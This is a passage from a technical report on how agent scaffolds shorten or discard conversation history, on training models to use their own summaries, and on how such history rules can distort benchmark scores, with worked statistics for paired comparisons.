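They applied this to 73 BrowseComp questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 triggered every removal strategy. With summaries, the agent finished 98.6 percent of the questions, but only 30.6 percent of its answers were correct. When the scaffold discarded everything, the agent finished only 54.8 percent of the questions, but 60.0 percent of its answers were correct. The total scores were almost the same, at 30.1 percent with summaries and 32.9 percent when everything was discarded.

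The second strategy's accuracy may be overstated, because the questions it finished could be the easier ones. Feng and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy on only the questions that the agent finished under every setting. They tested two other models, allowed 400 turns and varied how much history could build up before the scaffold discarded it. Answers were less accurate when the scaffold let more history build up. This is the best evidence here that a shorter history itself improves answers.

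Discarding everything also lets the agent start over. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) argues that a full window is often a sign of a poor search plan, and reports that starting over added 10.58 points on BrowseComp. Each restart gives the agent another chance to reach an answer. If each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of reaching one, the chance that at least one of five attempts does is 67 percent.

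Some of the gain therefore comes from extra effort, which full-history runs can use too. DeepSeek also ran several independent attempts per question and chose the one with the fewest steps. This scored about as well as discarding everything, but took many more steps in total. Xia and colleagues combined several full-history runs after filtering out those where the agent gave up or was unsure. On benchmarks with fewer such runs, this matched or beat removal for the same number of tool calls. Feng and colleagues found that with small turn budgets, removal helped little and some strategies scored below full history.

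The gain also varies with the questions and the model. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), discarding everything and checking the answer before submitting it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14.03 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 points on a harder search benchmark. Subagents, which worked best for Qwen3.5, gave GLM-4.7 its lowest average score of the seven removal methods.

### Training a model to use its own summaries

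A model can learn to work from summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely.

The model works on a coding task until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context budget remain. It then writes a summary and continues from its instructions, the summary and usually the last two turns. It can do this up to three times. The result of the task determines the reward for every part of the run, including the summaries. Li and colleagues don't grade the summaries separately, because a fixed measure of quality might miss the details that matter for continuing.

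Dividing a run into segments creates two problems for training. If every segment counted equally, runs with many compactions would have too much influence, so the method gives every token equal weight instead. Also, if the reward came at the end of each segment, an early summary would seem to lead directly to success, even though much of the work came later. The method therefore reduces the credit for earlier segments:

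```
corrected credit = (γλ)^N × credit within the segment
```

*N* is the number of tokens the model generated after that segment, and γλ is a factor slightly below one. With both corrections, the larger model scored 66.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 60.0 percent without the equal weighting and 63.0 percent without the reduced credit.

Li and colleagues trained two open-weight models, GLM-4.7-Flash with a budget of 64,000 tokens and GLM-4.5-Air with 80,000. The table gives average scores in percent over three runs on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

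| Added training | Compaction in the test | Flash, SWE-bench | Air, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 47.3 | 57.8 | 14.6 | 18.0 |
| None | Yes | 50.5 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | No | 52.5 | 58.3 | 16.9 | 20.2 |
| Without compaction | Yes | 48.2 | 62.5 | 12.4 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries not rewarded | Yes | 54.5 | 64.5 | 12.4 | 21.7 |
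| CompactionRL | Yes | 56.0 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 26.2 |

After training without compaction, the smaller model scored 52.5 percent on SWE-bench with its history intact but only 48.2 percent when the scaffold compacted it, though the larger model didn't have this problem. A test of compaction therefore partly measures how used to compaction the model is. OpenAI's gains on ARC-AGI-3 may have had a similar cause.

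Rewarding the summaries made them longer and more detailed. When Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the summarizer, the agent's score ranged from 49.0 to 55.5 percent.

They also trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a 160,000-token window. Using the whole window, it scored 64.0 percent on SWE-bench, slightly below CompactionRL's 66.4 percent. The agent with compaction had an advantage, because three compactions let it process up to 320,000 tokens in total. Its skill carried over only partly to running without compaction, where the CompactionRL model scored 61.8 percent in a 160,000-token window.

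### Forgetting that the agent can undo

Even a well-trained summarizer can leave out details the agent later needs, so some scaffolds keep the removed text available to the agent. Codex does this for GPT-6 Astra with the notes and searchable context windows described earlier. Astra adds to its notes from one window to the next, so it doesn't have to compress the same details repeatedly. At launch in September 2026, users had to turn the feature on, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The announcement doesn't compare scores with and without the feature.

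Franke lets the agent decide which tool results to archive. Every tool result gets an identifier. When the agent no longer needs some results, it lists their identifiers and writes a short note for each. The scaffold archives the originals and puts the notes in their place. Another command restores an original as a new message at the end of the conversation. The agent can't archive the user's instructions or its own messages. Once the prompt exceeds about 40,000 tokens, the scaffold reminds the agent to archive results it no longer needs.

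Franke used GLM-5.3-Flash to compare a run in which the agent forgot part of its history with one that kept everything. The agent was given a debugging task in a demonstration web shop, then an unrelated programming task. Forgetting reduced the final prompt from 912,492 tokens to 231,951 and the estimated cost from $4.38 to between $1.28 and $1.44. Both runs passed the two tests for the debugging task, but neither fully solved the programming task. The forgetting agent made 185 requests instead of 121 and took 17 percent longer.

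Some of that saving was luck, because in the run that kept the full history, one browser search returned about 2.5 million characters, which stayed in the prompt for the whole second task. The forgetting agent evidently never received an output that large, since its prompts were never big enough to contain one.

Other single comparisons were less favorable. On an application-building task, forgetting saved no tokens. On a design task, it cut total tokens by 63 percent, but the result earned 4 of 12 points instead of 6.

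### Do agents fetch what they need?

In the debugging comparison, the agent archived 26 results and restored none of them. Its notes may have been sufficient, or it may not have noticed when they weren't. Franke says the test therefore provides no evidence about retrieval.

The closest large test is in the second half of the study by Belcak and colleagues, which covers long documents. It compared giving the model the full documents in its prompt with keeping them in files, which the agent searched with shell commands and read in short passages. The table gives scores in percent, with the searching agent limited to 16,000 tokens.

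| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, in prompt | Opus 4.5, in files | GPT-5.6 Sol, in prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol, in files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (varied documents) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| RULER (mostly planted facts) | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

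The agents can clearly find what they need in a file. The size of the gains is less informative, because the two conditions differ in more than where the text is. RULER's inputs had 256,000 or 500,000 tokens, more than Opus 4.5's window of 200,000. On AA-LCR, the models with the documents in their prompts wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question, while the searching agents wrote about 3,000, so the agents also had more room to reason. A search command can also match or count words exactly, which a model reading a long text may not do reliably.

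The agent also learns from these questions what to look for. When a scaffold removes part of a history, the agent may have no such clue. In the earlier studies of clipped outputs, agents did not always try to recover missing text, even with a notice that it was missing.

Franke proposes a more direct test, in which the agent later needs a detail it has already archived. Researchers would measure whether the agent restores the detail and whether its work is then correct. To cover cases like the payments rule, the test would also need a later task that doesn't mention the archived detail.

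## How can benchmark results reveal that a scaffold withheld useful information?

Each score on a model leaderboard depends on both the model and its scaffold. If the scaffold removed text that the model would have used, the score understates what the model can do. Evaluators call this under-elicitation. It is hard to detect from the score alone, because the model gets a zero whether it lacked the information or the ability to do the task.

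Shortening the history can also narrow the gap between two agents' scores or reverse their ranking. On AppWorld, keeping only five turns shrank GPT-5 chat's lead over GPT-4.1 from 10.7 points to 0.6. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' bug-fixing tests, private reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score with full history but lowered it with summaries, so a leaderboard based only on summarized runs would have ranked the version without reasoning higher.

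Some leaderboards list the same model with several scaffolds, so readers can see how its score varies with the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) analyzed the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and found gaps between scaffolds much larger than most entries' standard errors. But the scaffolds also differed in how they ran commands, decided when to stop and recovered from errors, so the gaps may have little to do with how they handled history.

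*Failure as a Process* (2026) ran seven models, including GPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in each of three scaffolds. This design lets a researcher check whether one model's lead over another changes with the scaffold. If it does, some scaffold suits one of the models better, but the results don't show which feature of the scaffold is responsible.

### Limits that benchmarks inherited

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks in which the agent has to find a secret text, the flag. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) gave their agent the task and only its last three steps in each prompt. They allowed at most 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, and ended each run after 15 steps. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the eight models tested, could already accept more than 20 times as much input. The input and output limits add up to 8,000 tokens, just under the 8,192-token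 window of Llama 3 70B, which was also in the study. That may be why the limits were so low, since a limit that applies to every model has to fit the one with the smallest window, but Zhang and colleagues don't give this reason.

The agent forgot less than these limits suggest because every response had to include a plan, the current status and a numbered list of all commands so far. The model copied the list from one response to the next, often adding short results, so in one run on the hardest task the list had 13 entries.

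Zhang and colleagues later repeated the test with full history and an input limit of about 128,000 tokens. In the subtask rows, the agent answered a series of questions leading up to the flag.

| Measure and model | Last three steps | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Whole tasks, GPT-4o | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Subtasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9% | 41.2% |
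| Subtasks, GPT-4o | 28.7% | 29.5% |

Giving the models more history didn't help, but the test was weak. Each model attempted 40 tasks once, so one task changes the score by 2.5 percentage points. The 15-step limit apparently still applied, so there was little history to lose. A result for two models from 2024 also doesn't show that the same limit on history is harmless for a later model that works for hundreds of steps.

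The American and British AI safety institutes reached 26.5 percent on Cybench with a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes, while no model in the original study solved, without help, a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. But the institutes used a newer model, a different scaffold and a limit of 100 steps, so the gain can't be attributed to memory. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the best agents were held back by their reasoning and insight into security.

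Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) presented the benchmark's reference agent as a neutral tool for testing models, since AI companies may design their agents around the strengths and limits of their own models. By default, its successor summarizes the history when fewer than 8,000 tokens of the context window are free, according to *Terminus-2*, part of the documentation for Harbor, a framework that runs such benchmarks. One model call writes a summary, another reads only the summary and writes questions about missing details, and a third answers them from the full history.

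This threshold grows with the model's context window. It is 120,000 tokens for a 128,000-token window and 992,000 for a million-token window. However, if the underlying software doesn't recognize a model, the developer has to enter the window size. The sample configuration uses 128,000, and a developer who copies that number for a million-token model brings back the old limit.

If a prompt exceeds the context window, Terminus-2 deletes the newest messages until it has room to summarize. If two attempts at a summary fail, the agent continues with only its instructions, the task and the current state of the terminal. Harbor has a setting that turns summarizing on or off, but it gives no scores comparing the two.

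Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, has defaults that affect some models more than others. The table draws on UK AISI's *Options*, its compaction guide, and its *ReAct Agent*, which describes the standard agent.

| Situation | Default | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Long tool output | Limit of 16,384 bytes | The model sees about 14 percent of a 120,000-character log |
| Earlier private reasoning | Whatever setting suits each provider | Models from different companies may keep different amounts |
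| Full context window | The run ends | The agent can't finish its task |
| Compaction switched on | Starts at 90 percent of the window | Models with larger windows keep more |
| Compaction with unknown window size | Inspect assumes 128,000 tokens | A million-token model compacts at 115,200 |

Inspect prints a warning in the last case. Newly released models are the most likely to be missing from its database, so the newest and strongest models are also the most likely to get a limit that is too small.

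UK AISI's *Custom Tools* describes a separate limit for extremely long outputs. The model gets an error message if a command prints more than 10 MiB or if it tries to read a file of more than 100 MiB. It can then try a narrower command.

Recent software can have tight limits too. The terminal toolkit in *SETA* (2026), a project that builds training tasks for agents, shows only the first and last 500 characters of an output, less than one percent of the 120,000-character log. But it saves the full text to a file in the agent's environment, so the agent can read the rest.

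### Signs in the logs

Logs of individual runs are more informative than scores. Each of the following signs could come from lost history, but could also have another cause.

| Sign | How lost history could cause it | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated commands | The earlier result has left the prompt | The agent changed something and is testing again, or is waiting for a slow process | Whether anything changed in between |
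| Files read again | Masking or a summary removed the contents | The agent is verifying its own edit | Whether the earlier copy was still in the prompt |
| Solved subproblems reopened | A summary omitted the conclusion | New evidence contradicts the conclusion | What the agent observed just before |
| Long reasoning before every action | The scaffold discarded earlier reasoning, so the model works out the situation again | Every step is hard, or the effort setting is high | Whether the model thinks less when it keeps its reasoning |
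| Exhausted budgets | The agent spent its turns recovering information | The task is too hard or the commands are slow | How often runs with full history hit the same limit |

In one Cybench run, the scaffold kept only the last three steps of the agent's history and did not prompt it for a plan or a list of commands. The agent wrote an exploit script, ran it, listed the directory and read the target program. Then it printed its own script, ran it again and read the target program again. Zhang and colleagues attribute the repetition to lost context.

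That explanation fits most of the run. When the agent printed its script in step 5, the prompt no longer included step 1, in which it had written the script. When it reran the script in step 6, the result from step 2 was gone. But when it reread the target program in step 7, the prompt should still have included step 4, in which it had read the program before. The program was only 9,020 bytes, or roughly 2,300 tokens. Unless the 6,000-token limit had cut it or the published log leaves out some steps, the agent reread text it already had.

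Researchers therefore need a baseline in which the same model has its full history. If the model rereads files nearly as often then, the rereading is a habit and is weak evidence about the rule.

Exhausted budgets are equally ambiguous evidence that a scaffold withheld information. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, one Terminus-2 entry with a score of 64.7 percent ran out of time in 20.7 percent of its 445 attempts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that its median attempt used 58,400 input tokens. If this count covers all calls and includes cached tokens, at least half the attempts stayed far below the point at which Terminus-2 would summarize in a 128,000-token window, so summaries can't explain the failures among them. The longer attempts, which probably include most of the timeouts, would have to be examined to tell whether summaries contributed to their failures.

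Another warning sign is a score that conflicts with results on similar tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, yet it had finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone. The scaffold may not be the cause, since the model's training data had much more about Pokémon than about ARC Prize's unpublished games. Training data is a weaker explanation for another run OpenAI cites, in which the model won a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its training data ended. But that game is a sequel to a well-known one, so training data could still have helped. Such conflicts are a reason to read the logs, but they are not evidence that the scaffold is at fault.

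### A test with and without the rule

A controlled test needs a weak and a strong model, each run on the same tasks with the scaffold's history rule and with full history. Each model's version, reasoning effort, instructions and tools should stay the same in both conditions. Alternating between the conditions also helps, because a change in the provider's service during the test then affects both. If a scaffold discards reasoning and also deletes old turns, separating the two effects takes four conditions: neither rule, each rule alone, and both.

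Researchers can also vary the size of the limit, for example by clipping tool outputs at 4, 16, 64 and 256 kilobytes. If clipping withholds useful text, the score should rise with the limit and level off once most of the useful text fits. A score that rises and then falls suggests that very long outputs also do harm. If the score stays flat, the removed text may not have mattered, or few outputs may have been long enough to be clipped.

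For this reason, the logs should record every removal. Suppose the score on 500 tasks falls by 4 points, or 20 tasks, but only 100 tasks reach the limit. If the other 400 are unaffected, the score on the tasks that reached the limit fell by 20 points. Researchers can estimate this effect separately by comparing runs from both conditions that reached the limit. The two groups should be alike at that point because the rule has not yet taken effect. Selecting runs by their final length would be misleading because the rule can make a run longer.

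### The arithmetic of paired results

Suppose one model attempts 500 tasks under both conditions, with these invented results:

| | Solved with the rule | Failed with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with full history | 170 | 30 |
| Failed with full history | 10 | 290 |

The model solves 200 tasks with full history (40 percent) and 180 with the rule (36 percent). The rule loses 30 tasks and gains 10, for a net loss of 4 points. With *L* losses, *G* gains and *n* tasks, the standard error of this difference is:

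```
paired error = √( L + G − (L − G)²/n ) / n
             = √( 30 + 10 − 20²/500 ) / 500
             = 0.013, or about 1.3 points
```

The 95 percent confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 40 tasks with different results support the same conclusion. If the rule had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely among these tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur in about one of every 450 experiments.

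Someone who has only the two published scores has to treat the runs as independent:

```
independent error = √( 0.40 × 0.60/500 + 0.36 × 0.64/500 )
                  = 0.031, or about 3.1 points
```

Without pairing, the interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 10, so the same loss could be noise. The interval is wider because the calculation has to allow for one condition happening to get easier tasks, which can't happen when both conditions have the same tasks. An unpaired test would need about 3,000 tasks per condition to match the paired test's precision. When evaluators publish the result of every task, readers can do the paired calculation themselves.

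A single lost task proves little, because agents behave somewhat randomly and two runs with identical settings will also differ on some tasks. If a second run with full history lost 12 tasks and gained 11, perhaps a dozen of the rule's 30 losses would have happened anyway. The paired error already accounts for this randomness, but anyone who searches the 30 failed logs for missing text should expect to find none in some of them.

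Repeating each task several times reduces the randomness. For each task, the researchers subtract the success rate with the rule from the rate with full history, giving a difference d_i. The standard error of the average is:

```
error = standard deviation of all d_i / √n
```

Here *n* is still the number of tasks. If an agent attempts each of 500 tasks five times, *n* is 500, because the 2,500 runs aren't independent tasks.

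To find out whether the stronger model loses more, the researchers compare the two models' losses. Suppose a weaker model solves 100 tasks with full history and 98 with the rule, losing 14 and gaining 12. Its net loss is 0.4 points, with a paired error of about 1.0. The stronger model lost 3.6 points more. If the two estimates are unrelated, the error of that difference is:

```
√( 1.25² + 1.02² ) = 1.6 points
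```

The interval runs from 0.4 to 6.8 points, which barely excludes zero even with 500 tasks and paired results. Benchmarks with 40 or 89 tasks could detect this kind of difference only if it were very large.

### Equal budgets

A shorter history makes each call smaller, so the two conditions can't have equal turns, tokens and costs at once. In the earlier example of a 60-turn run, the prompts total 3.3 million tokens with full history and about 1.5 million with masking after ten turns. Under a shared limit of 3.3 million input tokens, the masked agent could take about 104 turns instead of 60, and it might score higher just because of the extra turns.

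A shared dollar limit could favor the agent without masking. If the masking boundary moves every turn, the masked agent would lose cache discounts and get fewer turns for the same money.

Researchers can avoid choosing a single budget by setting generous limits and recording turns, tokens, cost and time for every run. From the logs, they can calculate how many tasks each condition had solved by turn 30, by a million tokens or by $2. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, since an agent that knows it has 30 turns may hurry. If one condition solves more tasks on every measure, the result doesn't depend on the budget. If full history solves more tasks at equal turns but fewer at equal cost, shortening the history withholds useful information but may still be worth using.

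The count has to include the resources the rule itself uses. When Terminus-2 summarizes a history of 120,000 tokens, two of its three extra calls include the whole history, which adds about 240,000 input tokens. The extra calls also take time, and Terminal-Bench entries may not extend the time limits.

Inspect can limit messages, tokens, total time, working time and cost for each task. UK AISI warns that a message limit may fail when truncation is on. For example, if the limit is 100 messages and an agent's history is cut to 63 every time it reaches 90, that agent would never hit the limit, while an agent with full history would stop at 100. UK AISI suggests using a time or token limit instead. A token limit has the drawback described above, so researchers should also count actions. Cost limits depend on the prices the user enters, which have to reflect the discount for cached tokens.

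### Restoring the removed text

A lower score shows that the rule did harm, but not which missing text was responsible. To find out, researchers can look through a failed run for the first action that seems to result from missing text, such as retrying a fix that had already failed. They then restore the files and programs to their state just before that action, put the removed text back into the prompt and let the agent continue.

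They also need to continue the run from the same point without the text, because some second attempts succeed by luck. Suppose they run five continuations with the restored text and five without it for each of the 30 lost tasks. If 90 of the 150 continuations with the text succeed, compared with 45 of the 150 without it, the text raised the success rate from 30 to 60 percent. As a further control, they could insert an equally long but irrelevant passage, similar to the uninformative note that Pakhomov and colleagues used, to check whether any interruption helps.

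The result also depends on which text the researcher restores. A researcher who knows why the run failed can restore exactly the line the agent needs, but that amounts to a hint, because an agent with its full history would have had to find the line among thousands of others. This test shows only that the agent could have used the line if it had noticed it. Restoring everything the scaffold had removed by that point gives a fairer estimate of how much the rule hurt the agent's performance.

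Inspect makes such tests easier because compaction changes only what the model sees. UK AISI says the agent keeps the complete message history. Some other scaffolds save only clipped outputs, so researchers can't restore the missing text or measure how much there was.

### What evaluators disclose

Entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard make five attempts at each task and can't change the limits on time, processors, memory or storage, but each scaffold can handle history differently. Readers can see the scaffold's name, but they can't tell from it what threshold triggers a summary or how often the scaffold wrote one.

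The benchmark's team uses Terminus-2 for its own comparisons of models. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) explains that the team analyzed errors with this one scaffold to isolate differences between models. Using a fixed scaffold rules out differences in tools and instructions, but the same rule for handling history can still hurt one model's performance more than another's. ARC Prize deals with this by publishing separate, labeled scores for its own scaffold and for one that uses the provider's memory features.

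UK AISI recommends its standard agent as the baseline for judging more complicated ones, and says that hand-tuned agents often fail to beat it across varied tasks. For long runs, it recommends automatic compaction in most cases. This setting uses the provider's own service where Inspect supports it and a model-written summary elsewhere, so two models tested with the same setting may have their histories shortened in different ways. UK AISI suggests trimming or clearing old content only for short and medium tasks. This advice is for Inspect users, and the institute may choose other settings for its own evaluations.

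To judge a score, a reader needs to know the limit on tool outputs, the rule for shortening history and the threshold that triggers it, the assumed context window size, how private reasoning is handled, and the budget. Inspect can store a complete run configuration in one file, which evaluators could publish with their results. The number of runs in which each rule removed something would be equally useful and is easy to count. If a rule removed something in only 5 of 500 runs, it can't have changed the score by more than one percentage point.
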